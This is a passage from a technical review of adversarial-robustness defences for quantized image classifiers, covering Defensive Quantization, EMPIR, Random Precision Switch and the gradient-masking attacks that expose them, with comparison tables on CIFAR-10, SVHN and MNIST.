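The penalty has a much larger effect on a network with few bits. At 1 bit, it raises accuracy under attack from 9.0% to 51.3%. But without the penalty, the 1-bit network has a clean accuracy of only 42.0%, so it had not trained properly. With the strongest penalty, its clean accuracy is 95.8%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes low-bit training easier by keeping activations within the range that the quantizer can represent. That helps a network that must run at low precision anyway, but it is different from quantization itself being a defence.

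### Why R+FGSM replaced FGSM training

The main comparison uses R+FGSM training as its single-step baseline because plain FGSM training failed a preliminary check. In that check, Lin and colleagues trained the WideResNet with each method and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255, first directly and then with adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained VGG-16.

| Training method | Clean (%) | White-box FGSM (%) | Transfer FGSM (%) |
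|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.55 | 94.18 | 51.65 |
| R+FGSM | 91.61 | 51.65 | 87.39 |

The FGSM-trained network seems almost unaffected by an attack that uses its own gradients, yet it loses over 40 points of accuracy on examples built on another network. This pattern is gradient masking, and it also looks like catastrophic overfitting, though Lin and colleagues report no PGD test that would confirm the overfitting.

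The figure 51.65 appears twice, for two different networks under two different attacks. If both entries are right, each network correctly classified exactly 5,165 of the 10,000 test images under attack, which would be quite a coincidence. The R+FGSM entry agrees with the 52% reported for the same test in the main comparison. Nothing else in the paper confirms the FGSM entry, which may be a copying error. The conference version by Lin and colleagues has the same number in both places. The diagnosis does not depend on the exact value, since the text also describes the FGSM-trained network as much weaker under transfer.

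Replacing FGSM with R+FGSM was the right decision. R+FGSM training can also fail, as Wong and colleagues' erratic MNIST runs showed, but here the model kept 43% accuracy under PGD, so training had clearly not collapsed.

### Results against R+FGSM and PGD training

For both baselines, Lin and colleagues drew each training budget ε at random by taking the absolute value of a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 8/255 and capping it at 16/255. Half of the training budgets were below about 5.4/255, and about two thirds were below 8/255. PGD used a step size of 1/255 and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, rounded down, with ε in brightness levels. This gives 2 steps at 2/255, 10 at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255, in both training and testing.

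For the defence, they chose 1-bit activations and β = 0.002, where accuracy under attack had peaked in a trial with a 4-bit network. The CIFAR-10 results, in percent, are:

| Training method | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Transfer PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 64 |
| Defence alone | 95.9 | 53 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| R+FGSM | 91.6 | 52 | 43 | 11 | 91 |
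| R+FGSM with defence | 94.0 | 63 | 50 | 22 | 92 |
| PGD | 86.6 | 46 | 44 | 20 | 83 |
| PGD with defence | 87.5 | 53 | 50 | 22 | 86 |

Against FGSM attacks, Defensive Quantization alone looks as good as R+FGSM training and better than PGD training. Against PGD attacks at 8/255, its accuracy is 4%, compared with 43% and 44% for the two baselines, and at 16/255 it falls to 0%. The earlier results for different bit widths all used FGSM, so they provide little evidence of resistance to a stronger attack.

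The transfer results also count against Defensive Quantization on its own. Lin and colleagues write that it consistently improves robustness to transfer attacks, but it lowers accuracy under transferred PGD from 64% with ordinary training to 50% at 8/255, and from 42% to 27% at 16/255. Their claim is better supported when the comparison is with conventionally quantized networks, which do worse than full-precision ones under transfer attacks.

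Defensive Quantization does better when combined with adversarial training. It adds 7 points of accuracy to R+FGSM training and 6 to PGD training at 8/255, and it doubles the accuracy of R+FGSM training at 16/255. It also raises the clean accuracy of both. The two kinds of adversarial training are equally robust at both budgets when the defence is added, but R+FGSM training has 6.5 points more clean accuracy and needs less computation.

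The two baselines differ mainly at the smallest and largest perturbations. PGD training is well ahead at 16/255, with 20% accuracy compared with 11% for R+FGSM training. R+FGSM training is ahead on clean images and at 2/255, where it keeps 84% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 76% for PGD training.

Lin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a smaller WideResNet on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, but did not include a PGD-trained network.

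| Training method on SVHN | Clean (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | PGD, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Defence alone | 96.7 | 10 | 0 |
| R+FGSM | 96.6 | 30 | 6 |
| R+FGSM with defence | 96.6 | 47 | 17 |

The pattern is the same, but the gain from adding the defence to R+FGSM training at 8/255 is larger, at 17 points. On both datasets, the defence improves on adversarial training when added to it but is not a substitute for it.

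How much it adds is less certain, because the comparison lacks two controls. No full-precision network combines adversarial training with the penalty, and no network in the main comparison combines adversarial training with 1-bit activations without also using the penalty. The gains of 6 and 7 points on CIFAR-10 could therefore come entirely from the penalty, as most of the gain under FGSM did.

The PGD baseline also seems weak. In an appendix, as a control for a test of tanh-based quantization, Lin and colleagues trained a full-precision ResNet-18 with PGD, this time using Mądry and colleagues' settings. It kept 50.51% accuracy under Mądry and colleagues' PGD attack. The much larger WideResNet kept 50% with PGD training and Defensive Quantization combined, although the ResNet-18's clean accuracy was about four points lower.

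The WideResNet may have done worse because the random budgets made most of its training examples weaker than the 8/255 attack used in the test. Robust overfitting is another possible explanation. Lin and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and do not mention early stopping, which became recognized as important for PGD training only in 2020. If the penalty helped mainly by reducing robust overfitting, early stopping might have achieved much of the same gain.

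### The attacks by present standards

The tests were fairly thorough for 2019, with a white-box multi-step attack, transfer attacks and three perturbation budgets. The PGD attack is weak by present standards. Its ten steps of 1/255 can move a pixel value by at most 10/255, but a budget of 8/255 in each direction spans 16/255. If the starting points are spread evenly over the budget, about three in eight values start too far from their target limit to reach it. The PGD-20 attack of Mądry and colleagues takes 20 steps of 2/255.

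When a quantized network has 1-bit activations, the attacker has to rely on the straight-through estimator, whose gradients may not represent the true ones, according to earlier work that Bernhard and colleagues cite.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, illustrate how large the error can be. Under PGD-20 at 8/255, their VGG-16 with binary weights and activations kept 78% accuracy with one random start and 59% with twenty, but their improved attacks succeeded on nearly every image. Lin and colleagues' networks have full-precision weights, so they may mask gradients less, but a ten-step attack from a single start is not enough to tell.

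The transfer attacks do not settle whether gradient masking occurred, because their examples, generated on a VGG-16, had little effect on adversarially trained networks with or without the defence. Accuracy was always lower under white-box attacks than under transfer attacks, so the most obvious sign of masking is absent, but a milder form could still inflate the results.

R+FGSM training with Defensive Quantization gives 94.0% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, but the robust accuracy is probably an overestimate. Even the leading RobustBench entry has slightly lower clean accuracy, and the two most robust networks in the FastAT Benchmark, which are smaller, have similar robust accuracy but clean accuracies of only 81% and 82%. No published study appears to have run AutoAttack on Defensive Quantization.

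### Later attempts to reproduce the defence

Alizadeh and colleagues reimplemented the penalty to see whether it makes networks easier to quantize after training, and ran no adversarial attacks. With 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations, the penalty raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a VGG-style network from 79.10% to 86.30% but lowered a ResNet-18's from 85.51% to 83.31%. At full precision, both networks lost about one percentage point of clean accuracy, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported a gain. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the requirement that all singular values be close to 1, which they think is too strict and interferes with training.

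Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, report that they could not reproduce Defensive Quantization on other datasets and attacks, but do not explain what went wrong. They instead reprint its original 4-bit result under FGSM, 49.8%, next to 50.1% for their own defence. Since Defensive Quantization alone fell from 53% under FGSM to 4% under PGD, this comparison is very weak evidence of which defence is better.

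*ODG-Q* has the most useful replication because it includes PGD-trained networks with the same precision. All the networks are ResNet-20s with 4-bit weights and activations, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean (%) | White-box PGD-20 (%) | Transfer PGD-20 (%) | Training time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 | 9.1 | 22.8 | 40.5 |
| Defensive Quantization | 84.7 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 46.0 |
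| PGD, 5 steps | 72.1 | 54.5 | 44.0 | 365.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 65.5 | 62.0 | 43.7 | 445.1 |

The white-box attack was evidently too weak. Ordinarily trained networks kept between 9% and 24% accuracy at various bit widths, although PGD usually reduces their accuracy to about zero. For the PGD-trained networks, the transfer attack lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, so their true robust accuracy is at most about 44%.

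This correction doesn't change the ranking. Even if 44% is the right figure for PGD training, Defensive Quantization's 24.3% is about 20 points lower, and it is also likely to be too high. On MNIST at the same budget, Defensive Quantization kept 65.3% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 63.9% for ordinary training and 98.9% for 5-step PGD training.

The advantages of Defensive Quantization are clean accuracy and training time. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 12.6 points higher than with 5-step PGD training. Training took an eighth as long as PGD training and only 14% longer than ordinary training.

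## Mixed-precision and random-precision defences compared with adversarial training

Defensive Quantization runs a network at one fixed bit width. Two later defences use several, in the hope that an image altered to fool the network at one precision will not fool it at another. EMPIR runs three networks of different precisions and takes a majority vote, while Random Precision Switch changes the bit width of a single network at random. Their designers compared both with FGSM and PGD training, testing EMPIR as a replacement for adversarial training and Random Precision Switch as an addition to it.

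### How EMPIR works

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) observed in *EMPIR* that low-bit networks often resist attacks better than full-precision ones but classify clean images less accurately. Lin and colleagues, however, had found that ordinary quantization reduced robustness. To get both robustness and clean accuracy, *EMPIR* combined one full-precision network with two low-precision networks of the same layout, each trained separately from different random starting weights. For CIFAR-10, both low-precision networks have 2-bit activations, one with 4-bit weights and the other with 2-bit weights. Storing the weights of all three takes 1 + 4/32 + 2/32, or about 1.19, times as much memory as the full-precision network's weights alone.

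A vote has no gradient of its own, so Sen and colleagues attacked EMPIR with the average gradient of the networks that had voted for the winning class. Three of their four attacks had a budget of 25.5/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. BIM, which is PGD without the random start, and PGD itself each took 40 steps. The fourth attack, Carlini-Wagner (CW), looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake and has no fixed budget. The CIFAR-10 results, in percent, are:

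| Defence | Clean | CW | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.54 | 13.38 | 10.28 | 11.97 | 10.69 |
| EMPIR | 72.56 | 48.51 | 20.45 | 24.59 | 13.55 |
| FGSM training | 72.36 | 14.36 | 41.58 | 12.92 | 11.24 |
| PGD training | 73.55 | 12.62 | 12.45 | 10.97 | 8.52 |
| EMPIR with FGSM training | 73.62 | 45.73 | 31.67 | 29.55 | 14.74 |

Averaged over the four attacks, EMPIR keeps 26.78% accuracy, compared with 20.03% for FGSM training and 11.14% for PGD training. Without CW, however, FGSM training averages 21.9% and EMPIR 19.5%. Since CW has no limit on the size of its perturbations, EMPIR's 48.51% accuracy against it probably means that the attack's 50 iterations were too few.

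PGD lowered EMPIR's accuracy more than any other attack did, and under PGD it was less than three percentage points more accurate than the undefended network. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so every figure in the PGD column is close to chance.

The table also shows a warning sign of gradient masking, since FGSM lowered EMPIR's accuracy more than the 40-step BIM did. Adding a random start to BIM lowered accuracy by another 11 points.

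### A PGD baseline worse than no defence

The PGD-trained network had 8.52% accuracy under PGD, two percentage points below the network with no defence. There are good reasons to think the training had not worked, which would make this result less surprising.

Sen and colleagues generated the training examples with ε = 0.3, or 76.5/255, and tested at ε = 0.1. Mądry and colleagues had intended 0.3 for MNIST's high-contrast digits. At 0.3, an attacker can change every pixel value between 0.2 and 0.8 to the same shade of grey, which removes much of the content of an ordinary photograph. The mismatch between the training and test values may also have weakened FGSM training, through epsilon overfitting.

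Clean accuracy also suggests that PGD training did not make this small network truly robust to changes of 76.5/255. The network lost one point of clean accuracy, whereas Lin and colleagues' WideResNet lost eight points after PGD training with much smaller perturbations. A small network that had become robust to such large changes would have lost far more than one point.

Sen and colleagues further weakened the comparison by including only methods that lost less than 5% of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this rule excludes effective PGD training, which usually loses more than that, but admits PGD training that has had almost no effect.

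The table has no PGD-trained network for MNIST, so the EMPIR paper's presumably failed the rule. Yet Mądry and colleagues had already reported that PGD training on MNIST gave roughly 90% robust accuracy at this budget with almost no loss of clean accuracy. EMPIR kept 17.51% under PGD in the same setting, about 70 points less than a competent baseline would have kept.

Even the undefended network's 10.69% accuracy is odd, because PGD with such a large budget normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to about zero. The attack may have pushed each image away from the network's own prediction instead of its true label, as Kurakin and colleagues recommended to prevent label leaking. The network already misclassified about a quarter of the test images, and the attack would then have moved some of these to the correct class by chance. The MNIST results fit this guess, since the undefended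 network misclassified 1.13% of clean images there and kept 0.77% accuracy under PGD.

### The re-attack on EMPIR

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, including EMPIR, with attacks designed for each one. They read EMPIR's code and found that it already replaced the gradient of rounding with a usable approximation, so they expected plain gradient descent on the whole ensemble to break it.

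Their attack averages the class probabilities of the three networks,

f̂(x) = ⅓ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x))

and runs 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of f̂. This reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, or 7.9/255. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at a budget more than three times as large.

The attack is not ideal, as its inventors point out, because it targets the networks' average probabilities, which can disagree with their vote. Suppose two networks give the correct class a probability of 0.4 and a wrong class 0.6, while the third gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The vote is wrong by two to one, but the correct class still has the higher average, 0.57 to 0.43. An attack that targeted the vote directly might have removed the remaining 1.5%.

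In the FastAT Benchmark, plain PGD training keeps 44.33% accuracy at nearly the same budget, under the stronger AutoAttack. That network is larger than EMPIR's, but size cannot plausibly explain a gap of more than 40 points.

Sen and colleagues got their best average, 30.42%, by building EMPIR from FGSM-trained networks, but the re-attack results include no figure for that version. Tramèr and colleagues warn that many such combinations are less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defence makes adversarial examples hard to find, the attack used in training will also fail to find them, and the network will learn from weak examples. The same risk applies to any defence that changes the network during adversarial training, as Random Precision Switch does.

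### Random Precision Switch

The idea behind Random Precision Switch comes from *Double-Win Quant* (2021), by Yonggan Fu and colleagues. They quantized an adversarially trained network to different precisions without retraining and found that adversarial examples made at one precision transferred poorly to the others.

Rounding thresholds may explain this. Rounding to 2 bits magnifies the move from 0.45 to 0.52 into a jump of 0.33, but the jump is only 0.14 with 3 bits and 0.07 with 4. A perturbation that relies on pushing activations across the thresholds of one precision is much less effective at another.

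Fu and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, built this into both training and inference, alongside a chip designed to switch precision efficiently. One training update works as follows:

1. Draw a bit width at random from a fixed set.
2. Quantize the network's weights and activations to that width.
3. Attack the quantized network with FGSM, FGSM-RS or PGD-7 to make the training examples.
4. Update the shared weights on those examples, and draw a new bit width for the next batch.

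Each bit width has its own batch normalization layers because activations have different statistics at different precisions. The bit widths share all other weights, so the device stores one network instead of EMPIR's three. At inference, the device again picks a bit width at random.

The baselines are full-precision networks trained with the same attacks. For PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 was:

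| Training attack | Full precision (%) | Random Precision Switch (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41.48 | 64.08 | 22.60 |
| FGSM-RS | 41.76 | 59.33 | 17.57 |
| PGD-7 | 51.17 | 65.15 | 13.98 |

These baselines are sound, since the PGD-7 network resembles those of other careful studies and neither single-step network had collapsed. The gains from random precision are very large, though, and their order across training methods is strange. FGSM training is almost ten points behind PGD-7 training at full precision, but with random precision it is one point behind and nearly five points ahead of FGSM-RS.

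Random bit widths might stabilize FGSM training, as N-FGSM's noise does. But the pattern would also appear if most of the accuracy came from attacks failing to transfer between precisions, because training quality would then matter less.

This second explanation is hard to dismiss because the attacker in the test also draws a precision at random. With 12 equally likely widths and independent draws, the attacker's precision matches the one the network then uses only one time in twelve on average. The rest of the time, the test amounts to a transfer attack from one precision to another, even though the attacker has the network's weights and gradients.

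Two stronger attacks on the PGD-7 network reduced Random Precision Switch's gain over the full-precision baseline. Under AutoAttack, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.4, with 54.56% accuracy for Random Precision Switch and 47.18% for the baseline. Under a PGD attack that averages over all the precisions, Random Precision Switch had 60.14% accuracy, nine points above the baseline's result under ordinary PGD-20.

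The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 54.56%, so the 65.15% in the main comparison is at least ten points too high. Even 54.56% would be remarkable, because the most robust ResNet-18 on RobustBench trained without extra or synthetic images reaches 52.48%, and it does not need to run at reduced precision.

### Why the attack must average over the randomness

An attacker who computes a gradient at one bit width learns how to fool the network at that width. What matters against a random defence is the chance of success over all the widths it might draw. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, follows the average gradient:

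g = (1/M) Σ ∇ₓL(f_b(x + δ), y)

Here f_b is the network at bit width b, and the sum runs over all M widths. With a dozen bit widths, the attacker can compute this average exactly in a dozen passes per step, whereas for a defence that adds continuous noise, the attacker has to estimate it from random samples.

An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly has a further advantage. If an adversarial image fools the network at 3 of 12 widths, a single attempt succeeds 25% of the time, but the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Robust accuracy under one random draw is therefore a poor measure of robustness for a device that allows repeated attempts.

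Averaging can still miss adversarial examples. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that PGD on the average loss may find nothing even when a successful perturbation exists. Two linear classifiers are enough to show the problem. Let their scores after a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) be

s₁ = 1 + δ₁ − 0.1δ₂
s₂ = 1 − 0.1δ₁ + δ₂

where a positive score is correct, each δ may range from −1 to 1, and the defence picks either classifier with equal probability. Lowering both inputs fully gives two scores of 0.1, so both classifiers are still right. Lowering the first input and raising the second gives −0.1 and 2.1, which fools the first classifier and therefore succeeds half the time. Yet the average logistic loss is 0.64 for the useless perturbation and only 0.43 for the successful one. An attacker who maximizes average loss would report 100% accuracy,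 when the true figure is 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time. For each, it estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary, moves the input just far enough to cross it, and keeps the move only if average accuracy does not rise.

They tested it on pairs of networks, the first trained with PGD and the second trained on adversarial examples made for the first. The defence picks one of the two at random for each image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy in percent was:

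| Network | PGD training alone | Random pair, averaging PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |

Every pair scores about 9 to 15 points higher than its PGD-trained member under the averaging attack, but lower under ARC. More restarts would not have revealed this weakness, since averaging PGD with ten random restarts was slightly less effective against the ResNet-20 pair than a single run.

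The pairs use the PGD-trained network about 90% of the time. Their accuracy under ARC is within two points of 90% of that network's own accuracy, as if the second network classified nothing correctly.

A further experiment is closer to random precision because it selects each network with equal probability. It used three ResNet-20s trained so that adversarial examples for one would not transfer to the others. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, but none of those made for itself. When one of the three was chosen at random, accuracy was 43.36% under averaging PGD and 14.88% under ARC. The follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), modifies ARC for equal probabilities and finds the new version considerably more effective in that setting.

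No published study appears to have run either version on Random Precision Switch or Double-Win Quant. A drop to 15% is unlikely, because adversarial training should make the network fairly robust at each bit width. No single perturbation can lower accuracy at a given width more than one tailored to that width, so the average accuracy over all widths cannot fall below the average of their separate robust accuracies. If each width were as robust as the full-precision baseline, the true robust accuracy of Random Precision Switch would lie between about 47% and 54.56%, a gain of between zero and 7.4 points.

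### Later tests of random precision

How adversarial examples are made also affects whether they transfer between precisions. In *DNNShield*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) reimplemented the random-precision defence for VGG16 and ResNet50. They used CW and a related attack, EAD, to make adversarial examples at a fixed 16 or 4 bits, and tuned them so that the network assigned the wrong class with high confidence.

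Switching precision often restored the correct class when that confidence was low or moderate. As confidence rose, the share of examples classified correctly fell below 20% for most of the defences tested. A change in rounding can return an image to the correct class only if the image lies close to the decision boundary. These attacks had no fixed budget, so the results are not comparable with the 60.14% above. They do show that an attacker who can accept larger perturbations does not need to know the precision in use.

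Attackers can also get around the defence with adversarial patches, which alter a small region of the image without the usual limit on the size of the change. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, report that Double-Win Quant remains vulnerable to patches and that patches transfer well across bit widths. The evidence for transfer is mixed. On CIFAR-10, one type of patch fooled a full-precision VGG-16 87.17% of the time and a 2-bit version 76.67% of the time, but another type's success rate fell from 95.71% to 48.90%.

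Their tests with small perturbations are less convincing. The accuracy of a full-precision network trained with PGD-7 fell only from 78.25% on clean inputs to 74.53% under PGD-20 at ε = 0.03, so the attack was probably too weak.

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) apply random precision to speech recognition. Their defence switches at random between one 32-bit and two 16-bit floating-point formats and uses no adversarial training. They attacked an English speech recognizer at 32 bits until it transcribed every test recording as a sentence of the attacker's choice. When the recognizer then ran at random precision, 38.9% of the transcriptions no longer matched that sentence exactly.

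Every attack on the random-precision defence succeeded once the attacker averaged the loss over all three formats. For the German recognizers tested, the signal-to-noise ratio was only 1 to 2.4 decibels lower than under the ordinary attack. Pizarro and colleagues got better results by combining random precision with a detector based on the recognizer's uncertainty. An attacker could still evade the combination but had to add much more noise.

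### Adversarial training as a rival and as a foundation

EMPIR's evaluation compares its robust accuracy with that of adversarial training. The result depends on how well the designers of the new defence trained the baseline, and they have little incentive to train it well. EMPIR beat a PGD-trained network that had apparently learned almost no robustness. Comparing that network with published PGD results would have revealed this without a new attack.

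Random Precision Switch builds on adversarial training, so comparing it with adversarial training alone is meant to show how much the random bit widths add. A badly trained baseline matters less here because both sides use the same training method. It can still mislead, since the random bit widths can appear useful by repairing a flaw in the baseline, such as robust overfitting.

Adding a defence to an adversarially trained network also makes it harder to notice when the defence contributes no robustness. EMPIR and the random-precision speech recognizers had no adversarial training, so a suitable attack left them with almost no accuracy. A PGD-trained network with a useless defence added would still keep nearly half its accuracy, and the defence would seem to work. The figure to check is therefore the gain over adversarial training alone, which a weak attack inflates.

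A fairer baseline for a random defence would include each of its parts used alone. For Random Precision Switch, one would attack the trained network at each fixed bit width and compare the most robust width with the random mixture under ARC. If the best fixed width is at least as robust, there is no reason to switch. Dbouk and Shanbhag ran the equivalent test on their ResNet-20 pair and found that always using the PGD-trained network was the most robust policy.

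## Diagnostic attacks: is the robustness of low-bit networks real?

EMPIR's original evaluation used PGD, but a better attack removed nearly all of its measured robustness. Several studies have looked for the same problem in low-bit networks generally. Most examine binarized networks, whose weights, and often activations, can only be −1 or +1. These networks can look remarkably robust, but they also give attackers the least reliable gradients.

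### Binarized networks and the 71% claim

The best-known early claim comes from Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), who trained small networks on MNIST with binary weights and activations in the hidden layers for *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*. In some networks, one layer also rounded its weights randomly to +1 or −1 on every run, so that an underlying weight of 0.4 had a 70% chance of becoming +1.

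Galloway and colleagues attacked these networks with a version of CW that aims for a chosen wrong answer. After 100 iterations, a randomly rounded network with 64 filters in its first layer still had 71% accuracy, while the best full-precision network had 1.8%. The full-precision network had received PGD training, with 20 steps at 76.5/255 in its last five epochs. However, PGD training limits the change to each pixel, whereas CW minimizes the total distance over all pixels without a fixed limit. Galloway and colleagues acknowledge that PGD training is not claimed to protect against such an attack. It is unclear whether the 71% network also had adversarial training, because the paper's results table and conclusion label it differently.

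The attack was also unfinished after 1,000 iterations, when accuracy had fallen to 38% with random rounding and 19% with ordinary binary rounding. Without a limit on perturbation size, an attack's success rate mostly measures how well its search is going. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, therefore recommends reporting the size of the perturbations instead. Random rounding did not help by that measure, since the average perturbation size was 1.9, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary binary network of the same size.

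Galloway and colleagues explain that the network changes at each step of the attack, so the steps point in different directions and make little progress. Lin and colleagues object that the randomness misleads the attack without making the network robust, and that devices would need extra hardware to generate the random numbers. Galloway and colleagues do not describe averaging the gradient over the random draws.

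Averaging made a large difference against a similar defence, which adds random noise to the weights of an adversarially trained network. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested it on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255 in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The noise raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.94% to 63.40%. When the attack averaged over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 48.00%, lower than without the noise.

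Binary networks can mask gradients without randomness. The table gives MNIST accuracy under FGSM at 76.5/255 for networks with 256 filters in the first layer and no adversarial training. For the transfer attack, Galloway and colleagues trained a small substitute network to imitate each target's outputs.

| Network | White-box FGSM (%) | Transfer FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17 | 73 |
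| Binary | 78 | 39 |
| Binary with learned scale | 16 | 54 |

The binary network is by far the most robust under the white-box attack and the least robust under transfer. Galloway and colleagues traced this to its large outputs, which in the 64-filter version were about four times the size of the other networks' outputs. Large outputs make the network so confident that the gradient vanishes. The third network keeps its outputs moderate by multiplying its hidden activations by a small learned number, and the apparent robustness to FGSM disappears.

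PGD training was more useful than random rounding. Under the transfer attack, PGD-trained networks with 256 filters had 96.7% accuracy at full precision and 96.4% with scaled binary weights and activations, but 77.9% with random rounding.

### Tanh-based quantization after PGD training

Adversarial training does not rule out gradient masking. In 2018, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues reported that PGD-trained networks became much more robust when they passed activations through tanh and then rounded them. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 2-bit activations. They generated the adversarial examples for the transfer attack on a separate PGD-trained VGG-16.

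| PGD-trained network | Clean (%) | White-box PGD (%) | Transfer PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47 | 50.51 | 65.58 |
| Tanh, 2-bit | 81.60 | 71.03 | 61.57 |
| ReLU6, 2-bit | 78.97 | 48.90 | 59.44 |

Tanh quantization raises white-box accuracy by 20.5 points but lowers transfer accuracy by 4 points. The white-box attack also does less damage than the transfer attack. This is a sign of gradient masking, because the transferred images are all within the same perturbation budget and a white-box attacker could have used them too. The transfer attack found adversarial versions of at least 9.46% of the test images that PGD missed, even though PGD had the network's own gradients.

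The likely cause is tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs. Its slope at an input of 3 is about 0.01. The straight-through estimator gets the gradient past the rounding, but tanh then shrinks it about a hundredfold, and this can happen again at every layer. With ReLU6, whose slope is 1 between 0 and 6, the white-box attack is the stronger one, as it should be, and the quantized network is slightly less robust than the full-precision one.

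The transfer test shows that 71.03% is too high, but it only establishes that the true accuracy is at most 61.57%, a limit still above the full-precision network's white-box accuracy. The evidence that tanh quantization adds no robustness is its lower accuracy under transfer. A white-box attack that corrected for the flat slopes would be a better test.

### How FGSM++ and PGD++ restore the gradient

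Gupta and Ajanthan developed such a correction for binary networks. They first confirmed that the white-box PGD attack was weaker than it should have been. More iterations did not strengthen it, and examples transferred from a full-precision copy did more damage.

The gradient that an attacker follows is a product of two parts:

∇ₓL = (p − y)ᵀ J

Here p holds the probabilities the network gives to each class, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The Jacobian J describes how each output score changes with each pixel. The first part, the error signal, is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and this makes the gradient zero whatever J is.

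Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a score of 60 and the wrong class −40. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the wrong class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This is below the normal range of 32-bit numbers, so the computer may round it to zero, which would make the loss gradient zero too. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so they can follow a tiny gradient but not a zero one.

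The remedy, similar to Croce and Hein's, is to multiply all the scores by a positive constant β before the softmax. With β = 0.05, the scores become 3 and −2, and the wrong class has a probability of 0.0067. The network's answers stay the same, but the attacker has a gradient to follow:

∇ₓL = β (p(β) − y)ᵀ J

If β is too small, the probabilities become nearly equal, and the attack is probably less effective because it pushes towards all the wrong classes instead of the most promising one. On a PGD-trained full-precision network, a fixed β of 0.1 weakened PGD so much that measured accuracy rose from 48.73% to 61.27%.

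Gupta and Ajanthan propose two ways to choose β. The first, Network Jacobian Scaling, starts with the inverse of the Jacobian's average singular value, estimated from 100 images. It then lowers β where necessary to keep the correct class's probability below 1 − ρ, using the limit

β < −log(ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ))) / γ

where d is the number of classes and γ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With ten classes and their setting of ρ = 0.01, the limit is about 6.8/γ, or 0.068 for a gap of 100. The second method, Hessian Norm Scaling, tries 100 values for each image and picks the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

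FGSM++ and PGD++ are FGSM and PGD with rescaled scores. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD and PGD++ use 20 steps, and β is chosen by the first method.

| Network | FGSM (%) | FGSM++ (%) | PGD (%) | PGD++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 40.49 | 3.46 | 26.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 57.55 | 4.00 | 47.32 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 40.84 | 19.46 | 8.57 | 0.03 |
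| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 79.92 | 15.96 | 78.01 | 0.01 |
| PGD-trained ResNet-18, full precision | 62.38 | 61.43 | 48.73 | 47.17 |
| PGD-trained ResNet-18, binary weights | 56.13 | 55.54 | 42.77 | 42.14 |

Without adversarial training, the binary networks have essentially no robustness. This includes the VGG-16 with binary weights and activations, even though it seems to withstand PGD better than any PGD-trained network in the table.

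The PGD-trained networks lose less than two points under PGD++, so their robustness does not come from vanishing gradients. Binary weights reduce robustness. The most robust of three binary versions, which is the one in the table, is 5 points below full precision, and the least robust is almost 8 points below. Gupta and Ajanthan also trained with PGD++ and found that it performed about as well as PGD, so ordinary PGD training is an adequate baseline in this respect.

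Studies disagree on whether quantizing weights or activations causes the masking. Bernhard and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks using FGSM and BIM with perturbations of about 8/255. With binary weights alone, accuracy was 11% and 7% respectively, almost the same as at full precision. With binary activations as well, it was 66% under both attacks. They concluded that activation quantization causes masking and weight quantization does not, but Gupta and Ajanthan found masking with binary weights alone.

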